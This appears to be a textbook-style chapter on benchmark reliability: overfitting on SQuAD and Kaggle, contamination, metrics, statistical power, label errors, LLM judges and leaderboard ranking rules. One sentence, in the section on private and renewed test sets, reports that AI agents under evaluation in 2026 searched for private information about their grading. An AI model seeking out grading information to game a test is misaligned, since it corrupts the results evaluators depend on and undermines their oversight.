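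To measure the adaptivity gap, the researchers had to keep the distribution gap as small as possible. They drew 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles that SQuAD's makers used, avoiding those in the training and development sets. They used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. Workers on the same online marketplace then wrote 7,938 questions under the same instructions and time limits, for the original pay adjusted for inflation.

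The team ran over 100 submitted systems, unchanged, on these questions. The systems' scores on the old and new tests lay close to a straight line. Each extra point of F1 on the old test went with 0.92 points on the new one, and the average difference between the tests was only 1.5 points. Overfitting would have affected the later systems most, because they came after many more rounds of feedback. Their old scores would have kept rising while their new scores levelled off.

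The best systems lost slightly more than the weaker ones, probably because the new questions were a little harder to get fully right rather than because of overfitting. XLNet, the top system, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while an older system fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, using the development set for the old questions, and their average fell almost as much as XLNet's, from 95.1 to 92.4. They had practised on 500 training questions but had not tuned anything to the test set, so overfitting is unlikely to explain their drop.

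Comparing scores on the public development set with scores on the hidden test set can also apparently reveal misuse. The two scores matched closely for all but three systems, which had trained directly on the development set.

The result supports at least the modest claim that most of the rise in SQuAD leaderboard scores reflected a real improvement at answering new questions about Wikipedia, whatever caused it.

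### A different kind of text

Miller and colleagues made three more test sets in the same way, from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. The systems, still trained on Wikipedia, did worse on all three:

| Source of the new questions | Average drop for systems (F1 points) | Average drop for the researchers (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
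| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

Almost all of the 17-point drop on Amazon reviews must come from the change of text rather than from overfitting to the test set. The old score is the same in every comparison, so any inflation from overfitting should also have shown up on the new Wikipedia questions, where the average difference was 1.5 points. The human scores make it unlikely that the reviews were just much harder to understand.

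The researchers could not identify what in the new text caused the drop in scores. They checked whether the new sets had different types of answers, different sentence structures or more questions that required reasoning, but these differences explained little of it. Systems that scored higher on SQuAD still tended to score higher on the new text, even though all of them lost points.

Researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks found a similar effect. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than ten points, and University of Washington's *CSE 599 Empirical Foundations of Machine Learning* (2021), a lecture about this work, attributes the drop to changes in the images. The team had asked several workers whether each candidate image showed the intended object. When the team chose images that 73% of workers had accepted on average, close to the 71% for the original test set, accuracy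 fell by 12 points. When average acceptance was 85%, accuracy fell by 3 points, and at 93% it rose by 2. The systems were the same each time, so a small change in how the researchers selected images moved the scores by 14 points.

### Evidence from 120 competitions

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They compared the public scores, which teams saw during the contest, with the private scores. Kaggle normally splits the test data into public and private sets at random, so the comparison avoids a distribution gap and requires no new data.

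"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. The largest had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores agreed closely. In most of the others, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two points and about as likely to favor the public score as the private one, as we would expect from chance.

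Five competitions had larger differences, but they had other problems. One did not split its data properly at random. Three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, and with 90 examples the formula above gives a margin of 14 points even for a single system. The last had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. As with SQuAD's 46 articles, the number of examples overstates how much independent evidence the test contains.

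Overfitting should be most visible among the leading submissions, so the researchers examined the top 10% separately. They found some signs of it, typically amounting to less than one point of accuracy. Using a statistical test, they also found more large gaps than random division alone should produce. The test is hard to interpret, though, because it treats submissions as unrelated when many used the same software, and because even a tiny gap counts as significant when the test set is very large. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

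They also question whether restricting the use of test sets makes results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle limits how often teams may submit. The competitions show only that overfitting was small under such limits.

### Why the worst case did not happen

Unlike the coin-flipping attacker, builders want a system that works, and most of their changes have some reason besides the last test score. Researchers have also identified two more specific explanations.

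One reason a test set can withstand repeated submissions is that systems resemble each other. If two systems fail on nearly the same questions, the second score reveals little new about the test answers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar in this sense, and showed mathematically and by experiment that this keeps a test set reliable for longer. Similar systems can still differ in quality, since two that agree on 85% of the images could be as much as 15 points apart in accuracy.

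The other explanation is that researchers mostly publish a system when it clearly beats the previous best, and tend to ignore small changes in either direction. Blum and Hardt observe that people who use a test set only in this way are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives both explanations but does not treat them as complete.

### When the test is in the training data

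Adaptive overfitting requires many scores, but contamination can happen before a model has received any, so limits on submissions don't prevent it. According to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, people have downloaded popular benchmarks millions of times. Copies of the questions and answers can end up in code repositories, papers and discussions, and from there in the web text that language models train on.

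A developer can search its training data for test material. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described a search for matching runs of up to 13 words. The search flagged over 90% of the examples from SQuAD 2.0, but when the researchers inspected the matches, they found only the Wikipedia passages, not the questions and answers. Such a search can also miss paraphrased or translated test questions, which may share no long run of words with the originals.

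Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, but they can sometimes test the model for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a test based on the order of questions in a benchmark file, which is usually arbitrary. A model that was not trained on the file should assign the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If it consistently assigns the published order a higher probability, it was probably trained on the file. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it does not show how much training on the file changed the model's score.

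To measure the effect on scores, researchers can write new questions, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD. A team at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, reported that some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems, while the strongest models lost very little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the original problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. These losses are smaller than the 19-point lead on GSM8K that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to training on similar material. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that general preparation for a test can matter more than having seen its questions.

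### Private and renewed test sets

Some newer benchmarks have returned to SQuAD's approach. For the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, teams uploaded programs that ran without internet access on hidden puzzles. This is much harder with a commercial model, because its developer will not hand over the program. The evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's computers and trust the company not to keep them for training.

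It also matters who has access to a private test set. In January 2025 the research organization Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, introduced in 2024, takes many of its questions from recent mathematics competitions, papers and news articles, so that a model is unlikely to have trained on them. But a new set may be easier or harder than the last, so a score from January may not be comparable with one from June. The organizers therefore have to rerun older models on the new questions, which they can do only while those models remain available.

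Evaluators now also have to protect their tests from the systems they are testing. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation looked for private information about how they were being graded, according to the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) and OpenAI's own account.

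## Scoring answers automatically

SQuAD's test set has over 9,500 questions. A person who spent 20 seconds on each answer would need about 53 hours to grade one system, and teams have submitted more than a hundred systems. A scoring program grades a system in seconds and costs almost nothing, so a team can quickly find out whether an idea worked. The program also applies the same rule to every team every year, whereas human graders get tired and disagree with each other.

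The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide for people who build benchmarks, adds that academics need ethics approval to collect human judgments, which discourages them from using benchmarks that require such judgments. People can often recognize a good summary without being able to write a rule for one, so the guide goes too far when it argues that benchmark makers who rely on human graders lack a well-formed idea of good performance. A program does need a rule to score answers, however, and every rule scores some of them incorrectly.

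### Exact match and F1

SQuAD's two metrics both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is 1 if an answer is then identical to any of the reference answers that people marked, and 0 otherwise. F1, the more lenient metric, combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the system returned:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

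Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which people marked different amounts of text. Suppose a system returns "movement of the monsoon trough" and the reference answer is "monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so the system's answer has four words, two of which are in the reference, and precision is 2/4. Both reference words appear in the system's answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 · 0.5 · 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and exact match is 0.

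F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system gains little by returning a whole passage. If the correct answer were two words long and the system returned all 120 words of the passage, recall would be perfect but F1 would be only 0.03.

The program calculates F1 against each of a question's reference answers and keeps the highest score, so an answer that matches any one worker's gets full credit.

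F1 gives every word the same weight and ignores word order. Suppose the right answer is "19 October 1512" and the passage also mentions 19 October 1513. A system that returns the later date gets two of the three words right and scores 0.67, the same as the monsoon answer with its harmless extra words. Exact match gives no credit for the wrong date, but it also scores the monsoon answer as zero.

The choice of metric can change a system's score more than most improvements to the system do. For example, Stanford's feature-based system found the sentence containing the answer 79.3% of the time, almost twice its exact match score.

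### When accuracy misleads

Most GLUE tasks have only two or three possible answers, and for many of them accuracy, the percentage of right answers, is good enough. Accuracy works badly when one answer is much more common than the other. In CoLA, for example, the system decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and most of the sentences are, so a system that always answered "grammatical" would be right most of the time.

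Suppose a test has 700 grammatical and 300 ungrammatical sentences. A system that always answers "grammatical" is 70% accurate, though it has learned nothing. Another system that correctly labels 490 of the grammatical sentences and 210 of the ungrammatical ones is also 70% accurate, though it can clearly tell the two kinds apart to some extent.

GLUE therefore scores CoLA with the Matthews correlation:

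M = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that the system classifies correctly. FP is the number of ungrammatical sentences it accepts, and FN is the number of grammatical ones it rejects. M ranges from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. In the example, the system that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention, because the formula divides zero by zero, and the other scores 0.37. Two of the baselines that Wang and colleagues tested on GLUE scored 0.0 on CoLA.

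GLUE reports both accuracy and F1 for MRPC and QQP, the two tasks in which a system judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. F1 compares the pairs that the system calls equivalent with the pairs that really are. A system can still get a high F1 without comparing the sentences. About 68% of MRPC's pairs are equivalent, so a system that always answers "equivalent" has perfect recall and an F1 of about 81, compared with 84.4 for GLUE's best baseline.

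### From thirteen numbers to one

To get GLUE's overall score, its makers first average the two metrics of any task that has two, then average the nine task scores. Their best baseline got these results, with correlations multiplied by 100:

| Task | Metric | Result | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| SST-2 | accuracy | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | accuracy / F1 | 78.0 / 84.4 | 81.2 |
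| QQP | accuracy / F1 | 84.3 / 63.1 | 73.7 |
| STS-B | two correlations with human ratings | 74.2 / 72.3 | 73.25 |
| MNLI | accuracy on familiar / unfamiliar kinds of text | 74.1 / 74.5 | 74.3 |
| QNLI | accuracy | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| RTE | accuracy | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | accuracy | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The task scores add up to 630.25, and dividing by nine gives an overall score of 70.0. Without the first step, tasks with two metrics would count double and the overall score would be 71.7.

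The average combines numbers that mean different things. Guessing scores about 0 on CoLA and about 50 on SST-2, so 33.6 on CoLA is further above chance than it looks. The 65.1 on WNLI is the score for always giving the more common answer, which the makers entered instead of a result from the trained network.

Wang and colleagues weighted SuperGLUE's tasks equally, as in GLUE, because they knew of no fair way to choose different weights. Equal weighting is still a choice about how much each task should count. The Center for AI Safety's guide nevertheless strongly favors a single average, because researchers are more likely to use a benchmark they can report in one number.

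### How much of a score is luck

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far luck is likely to move a score, gives wide margins because it has to hold for any accuracy, and accuracies near 100% vary less. If a system's accuracy on n independent questions is p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy, this is 4.9 points on WNLI's 146 test items and 0.4 points on MNLI's 20,000.

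SuperGLUE's pronoun task, WSC, has 146 test items. One more right answer raises the WSC score by 0.68 points and the average over SuperGLUE's eight tasks by 0.09. If two systems' averages are a tenth of a point apart, one WSC answer may account for nearly all of the difference.

The problem is no smaller with some newer tests. The mathematics competition AIME has 30 problems a year, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points at 90% accuracy. Evaluators often run a model several times on each problem, which reduces the randomness in its answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

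To compare two systems on the same test, researchers can ignore the questions that both got right or both got wrong. McNemar's test uses only the others. If one system alone is right on b questions and the other alone is right on c, the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If two systems are equally good, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so researchers usually treat a higher value as evidence of a real difference.

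Suppose two systems disagree in this way on 100 of MRPC's 1,725 test pairs. If the split is 60 to 40, the better system leads by 20 pairs, or 1.2 points, and the result is 4.0, which just passes. If the split is 55 to 45, the lead is 0.6 points and the result is only 1.0, so the lead could easily be luck.

### Statistical power

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) asked in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* whether language benchmarks were large enough for the comparisons researchers made on them. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference. By convention, 80% power is adequate.

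They estimated the smallest improvement over the best system of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power. To do this, they had to predict how often a new system would agree with the old one, which they based on earlier submissions. They compared the results with the average gain in papers that had claimed a new best score:

| Test set | Test examples | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
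|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 146 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (familiar kinds of text) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 8,862 | 0.56 | 2.23 |

On WNLI, MRPC and SST-2, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. WNLI was almost useless for comparing top systems, because the best one already scored 94.5% and a new system would need a nearly perfect score to beat it by 5.26 points, the smallest gain that could be detected reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

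Low power also makes published gains look too large. Suppose 65% of all people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A survey of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of showing a significant preference for B, because at least 18 of them have to choose it. That is 72%, so every survey that finds one overstates how popular B is.

Card and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate statistical power before running a comparison, and that benchmark makers size a test set by the smallest difference they want to detect. They suggest enlarging or retiring tests such as MRPC and SST-2. They also ask leaderboard owners to release every system's development-set answers, because calculating power requires knowing how often two systems agree. The Center for AI Safety's rule of thumb is a few thousand test examples, enough to detect an improvement of 1%. By the estimates above, this is about right for RTE,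 while MRPC falls short.

### Wrong labels

A larger test set does not help if its labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten well-known datasets for such errors. A classifier predicted each item's label without having trained on that item, and an algorithm flagged items where the prediction strongly contradicted the given label. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, or each of a sample of flagged items in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

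About half of the flagged items were errors. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, and may be higher because nobody checked the unflagged items. Rates for individual datasets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of quick drawings. A set of film reviews had 2.9% and ImageNet had 5.8%.

Newer tests have similar problems. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. A model that knew every right answer could therefore lose several points, and a model that scores close to 100% may have learned some of the wrong answers. In its own Arabic tests, the Jais 3 team reviewed every item that at least one strong model had failed. It removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, and 18.2% in one medical test.

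How often reference answers are faulty depends heavily on the type of question. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026), which converted English tests into Korean speech tests, reports faulty reference answers for 13.4% of the items from Web Questions, a set of short factual questions, but only 0.1% of the items from a set of reasoning problems. Many of the faulty Web Questions items had several acceptable answers or answers that change over time.

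Some of these errors spread from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for wrong labels using the answers of 114 models. On a hard question with a correct label, stronger models should agree with the label more often than weaker ones. If they agree less often, the label is probably wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels, although other language models made that judgment.

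When Land and Bikel inspected flagged items, they found mistakes copied from older datasets, questions with no single best answer, and labels that came from a mechanical rule. In one item, the supposedly better answer was that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

Known labeling errors can also help identify models whose scores are suspect. One model that scores other models' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. It had either trained on the test data or been fitted too closely to this type of benchmark, but its answers alone were not enough to tell which.

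Wrong labels do not necessarily change a ranking. Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in ImageNet and another image benchmark, and the models stayed in the same order. But on the mislabelled images, larger models predicted the wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. If mislabelled images had made up another 6% of the ImageNet test, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

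### One label each, or several?

Benchmark makers often pay several people to label each test item and use the majority answer, as was done for MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that this usually wastes money if the aim is to find the better of two systems on a task with two possible answers. With a large enough budget, it is better to label more items once each.

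Suppose a benchmark maker can afford 1,500 labels and each labeller is right 80% of the time. The maker could label 1,500 items once or 500 items three times. If one labeller is right with probability q, a majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, so labelling each item three times raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%.

Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between two systems, because the better one loses points for right answers. If a fraction q of the labels is right, the average measured gap is 2q − 1 times the true one. When 80% of single labels are right, a true lead of 1 point appears as 0.60 points with single labels and 0.79 points with majority labels from three labellers, which is 1.32 times as large. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items helps more, because it reduces random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. With three labellers,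 voting multiplies the measured gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5.

This comparison gives an intuition for the result but doesn't prove it. Dorner and Hardt proved it for large budgets and found no exceptions in the several billion small cases they calculated exactly.

The theorem assumes that labelling errors do not favor the worse system. They could if that system had trained on the test labels, or had learned the labellers' habits as the larger image models did. The theorem also assumes that unlabelled items are cheap. It concerns only rankings, so single labels are a poor choice if the exact accuracy matters. Dorner and Hardt still advise benchmark makers to collect several labels per item in a small pilot sample, to find out where people disagree and improve the instructions.

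The scoring program accepts any of SQuAD's extra answers instead of taking a vote among them, so the theorem does not imply that collecting them was a waste of money.

### Free-form answers

SQuAD and GLUE don't use free-form answers, but people now mostly ask language models for explanations, summaries and advice, which models can word in many ways.

Counting shared words can misjudge whether an answer is correct. If the reference answer is "The drug is safe for children," SQuAD's formula gives "The drug is not safe for children" an F1 of 0.91 and "Kids can take it without risk" an F1 of 0. Older metrics for translations and summaries, such as BLEU and ROUGE, have much the same weakness because they also compare words and phrases with a reference text.

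People can grade such answers, but studies that use human graders are often too small. Card and colleagues examined 41 papers from a 2019 conference, and 69% of the experiments whose size they could determine used 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three graders and 100 items, could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more, given the usual variation between graders.

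Evaluators therefore increasingly ask a language model to judge the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which popularized the method, describes judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that score one answer at a time. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as systems are added, and 100 systems form 4,950 pairs. Scoring single answers takes fewer judgments, but the judge may miss small differences, and the scores can shift if the evaluator changes judges. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human graders over 80% of the time, about as often as the graders agreed with each other.

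The same paper measured several biases in the judges of 2023:

- **Position:** when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.
- **Length:** the researchers padded answers by rewording items already in a list. Two other judges fell for this in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.
- **Self-preference:** GPT-4 favored its own answers by about 10 percentage points compared with human graders, though there was too little data to be sure of the cause.

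Language models that judge answers may also be unable to score them on a fine scale. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores matched only three distinguishable levels of quality in human ratings, and scores from 6 to 10 were effectively one level.

Agreement with people is a weak test of a judge when people cannot tell which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested judges on pairs of answers to hard problems, where one answer was objectively correct. GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, did only slightly better than guessing. Judges have since become much stronger, but so have the models whose answers they judge.

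### Correcting a biased judge

A judge can be right most of the time and still rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions might serve as the labels, with 80% of them right. Models A and B both answer those 80% correctly. On the rest, A gets a quarter right and B gets half, so their true scores are 85% and 90%. But each right answer on the rest contradicts the judge's label and counts as a mistake, so A is given 95%, B is given 90%, and a perfect model would be given 80%.

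Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a reversal always happens when every model is right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fully meet this condition. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, supplied the labels used to score ten leading models, their order changed a lot but did not fully reverse. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections.

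Evaluators can correct the bias if people grade a random sample of the same answers:

corrected score = average judge score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

If the judge's overall score for a model is 80%, but its score on the human-graded sample is 5 points too high, the corrected score is 75%. This correction is right on average whatever the judge's biases are. But the 5 points are estimated from a limited number of human grades, and more verdicts from the judge do not make that estimate more precise.

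The amount of human work the judge saves depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that, even with the best possible correction, n human grades combined with the judge's verdicts are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) human grades alone. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. An evaluation that needs 1,000 human grades without a judge therefore still needs at least 500 with such a judge. Even when a strong model makes few mistakes, this judge gives at least as many wrong verdicts as the model gives wrong answers.

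In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the saving was usually smaller than this limit. It exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty, instead of just marking answers right or wrong, increased the saving a little.

An automatic judge could save more human grading when judging an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a third as many mistakes as the model it grades, one human grade used alongside the judge could be worth up to six used alone. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that base their verdicts on explicit checks instead of only reading the answer. These checks seem most promising for tasks like programming, where a judge can run the code.

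## Leaderboards and the rules for ranking systems

A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores. Teams upload their systems' answers to GLUE's website, where a public table ranks each system by its average task score and also lists its score on each task.

### Who may enter, and what they must disclose

GLUE accepts any system that can answer all nine tasks, however it works. Teams need not make a serious attempt at every task. Until about 2019, many did not try to solve WNLI, the small pronoun task, and submitted the more common answer for every item.

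SuperGLUE also lets a team train eight unrelated models, one per task, and enter them as a single system. GLUE's makers had already chosen not to forbid this, although it looks odd for a benchmark of general language understanding. They expected the approach to be uncompetitive because some tasks have little training data.

The rules about data are stricter. Entrants to SuperGLUE must use the benchmark's own copies of its eight datasets. Other public versions sometimes divide the examples differently, so a team that trained on one could see some of SuperGLUE's test questions with their answers. Teams also may not use the unlabelled test inputs to develop their systems.

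Wang and colleagues also added a rule about credit. Other researchers had made most of the data, and they would get no recognition from a paper that cited only SuperGLUE. Entrants therefore have to name and cite every dataset they use, including those in the benchmark, to have their paper listed on the leaderboard. The rules in the SuperGLUE paper do not require teams to release their models, or to report training costs and the number of versions they discarded.

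The leaderboard rules do not stop a company from advertising its place in the table. In January 2021, Microsoft announced on its research blog that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE. This would have broken the rules at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992 to compare search systems on shared document collections. Participants may publish their results as research, but they agree not to base advertising claims on them. The aim is to keep TREC a research workshop rather than a sales contest. A company can enter an unfinished or unusual system without worrying that a competitor will use a poor result in advertising against it.

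### An average is a voting rule

Suppose three systems get these scores on three tasks:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 60 | 75.0 | 2.00 |
| B | 70 | 72 | 62 | 68.0 | 1.67 |
| C | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66.0 | 2.33 |

A has the highest mean score because of its 25-point lead on task 1. B has the best mean rank because it wins task 2 and never comes last. Someone who wants a system without a weak spot might rank systems by their lowest task score, which would put C first.

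The scores alone do not determine which rule is right. The mean score gives a point the same weight on every task, although points may be much easier to gain on some tasks than on others. The mean rank does not account for the size of a lead, so B's two-point lead over A on task 2 counts as much as a twenty-point lead would.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat ranking systems across several tasks as an election, with the tasks as voters and the systems as candidates. Most benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE, average the scores. Others use only the order of systems on each task. HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford, ranks a model by how often it beats another model on a task, which is much the same as using its mean rank.

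A well-known weakness of rules based on order is that adding new systems can reverse the order of two existing ones, even when the scores of those two stay the same. Suppose two systems, D and E, are added to the example. Both score between A and B on task 1 and come last on the other tasks. B drops from second to fourth on task 1, so its mean rank worsens to 2.33. A's mean rank is still 2.00, so A now wins. A developer could exploit this by entering weaker copies of its own system.

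The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule of this kind avoids every such problem. In Zhang and Hardt's version, for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three systems, no method that uses only the order on each task can do all of the following:

- produce a ranking whatever the orders on the tasks are;
- put X above Y whenever X beats Y on every task;
- keep the order of X and Y the same when other systems join or leave;
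- avoid letting one task decide the whole ranking.

The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores, because averaging uses the size of each lead. But averaging has a similar weakness. Suppose task 1 is a yes-or-no task and its organizers replace 90% of the labels with coin flips. Every system's score moves towards 50, and A, B and C should now get about 54.5, 52.0 and 51.6. The order on task 1 is unchanged, but A's lead over B has shrunk from 25 points to 2.5. B's overall average is now 62.0 and A's is 61.5, so B wins.

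### Varied tasks make a ranking less stable

Zhang and Hardt used this kind of label noise to measure how much a ranking depends on the scale of its tasks. For each benchmark that averages scores, a program searched for the mix of noise that would change the overall ranking most. They also measured how much the rankings of the systems differed from task to task, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random.

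Their results for three language benchmarks are below, with the largest change in rank converted into a number of places. The company Hugging Face runs OpenLLM, a leaderboard for openly available models whose six tasks range from school mathematics to common sense.

| Benchmark | Systems | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of systems that changed order | Largest move by one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
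| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |

Across all the benchmarks that average scores, disagreement between tasks and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96. This figure probably overstates the relationship, because the comparison includes two artificial extremes that make a high correlation easier to get. One benchmark repeats a single task a hundred times, and the other has entirely random scores. It was also easy to enter a model in OpenLLM, so part of that benchmark's instability may come from odd models rather than varied tasks.

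The search looks for the worst case and could destroy up to about 99% of a task's labels, which no organizer would do. But when Zhang and Hardt required at least half of the labels in every task to survive, one model on OpenLLM could still move about 45 places. Even in the GLUE row, where the tasks mostly agree and few pairs changed order, one system could move through most of the leaderboard.

For HELM and ten other benchmarks that use only the order of models, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and looked for lower-ranked models whose inclusion would change the order of this top group. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model moved at least half the length of the list. However, several of the lists had only about five models, so half the length was only two places.

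This trade-off is a problem for a benchmark like GLUE, which combines tasks to measure something general. If every task ranks the systems in the same order, one task would have been enough, but if the rankings differ, the winner depends partly on how the benchmark's makers happened to scale and combine the scores. Publishing the task scores beside the average at least lets readers apply a different rule.

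### Rankings carry over better than scores

Even a stable ranking is of limited use if it holds for only one set of questions. The best evidence that rankings hold on new data comes from image recognition. For example, every system scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but their order hardly changed.

Methods also carry over from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories, to ImageNet, a much harder task with over a million larger pictures in 1,000 categories. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph and colleagues at Google (2018) used a program to find the network component that worked best on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of it to build a network for ImageNet. That network classified 82.7% of the images correctly, 1.2 points more than the best human-designed network. The result covers one successful design and doesn't compare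 whole rankings across the two datasets.

In the ImageNot experiment, researchers retrained every system on a new dataset. The whole ranking stayed in the same order as on ImageNet, and each system's improvement over earlier ones was similar in size. Because the systems were retrained, this result applies to the methods used to build them. It does not show that a model already trained on ImageNet would keep its rank on unfamiliar pictures.

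For language, the evidence is more mixed. Miller and colleagues tested SQuAD systems on other kinds of text without retraining them. The systems scored lower but kept roughly the same ranking. However, all the questions had the same format, with the answer in a passage.

The low disagreement between GLUE's tasks is also encouraging, because a system's place on one task is a fairly good guide to its place on the others. But the 87 systems ranged from weak to very strong, which makes agreement more likely. Two systems near the top may be less than a point apart, and their order is much less likely to be the same on other tasks.

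Large language models are the hardest to rank. In the "train-before-test" study, benchmarks agreed noticeably more often on which of two models was better after every model had received the same fine-tuning. This fits the ImageNot result, since the systems there were also equally prepared. Public rankings usually compare today's models without equal preparation.

### What a single rank leaves out

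Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford criticized language leaderboards in economic terms in *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (2020). They treat both the leaderboard and the people who use language systems as consumers who get different benefits from the same model.

On a leaderboard, an improvement counts only if it moves a system past another one. A small gain in accuracy may make no difference to the ranking, while a further tenth of a point may put the system in first place. A company that uses the system gets some value from every gain in accuracy, but also from a smaller model, faster answers and a lower electricity bill. When a leaderboard ranks by accuracy, size and speed don't affect a system's position, so a team can make its model ten times larger for a slight gain without losing rank.

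Google's T5 came close to the human score on SuperGLUE in 2019. The version with 3 billion parameters scored 86.4 and the version with 11 billion scored 88.9. The leaderboard ranks the larger version higher, but a user with one graphics card might reasonably give up 2.5 points to use the smaller one.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboards require teams to report practical figures such as model size, energy use and response time. This seems a modest request, because it doesn't change the ranking and lets readers weigh these figures against accuracy themselves. Combining everything into one score would be harder, since somebody would have to decide how many points of accuracy make up for an extra second of waiting.

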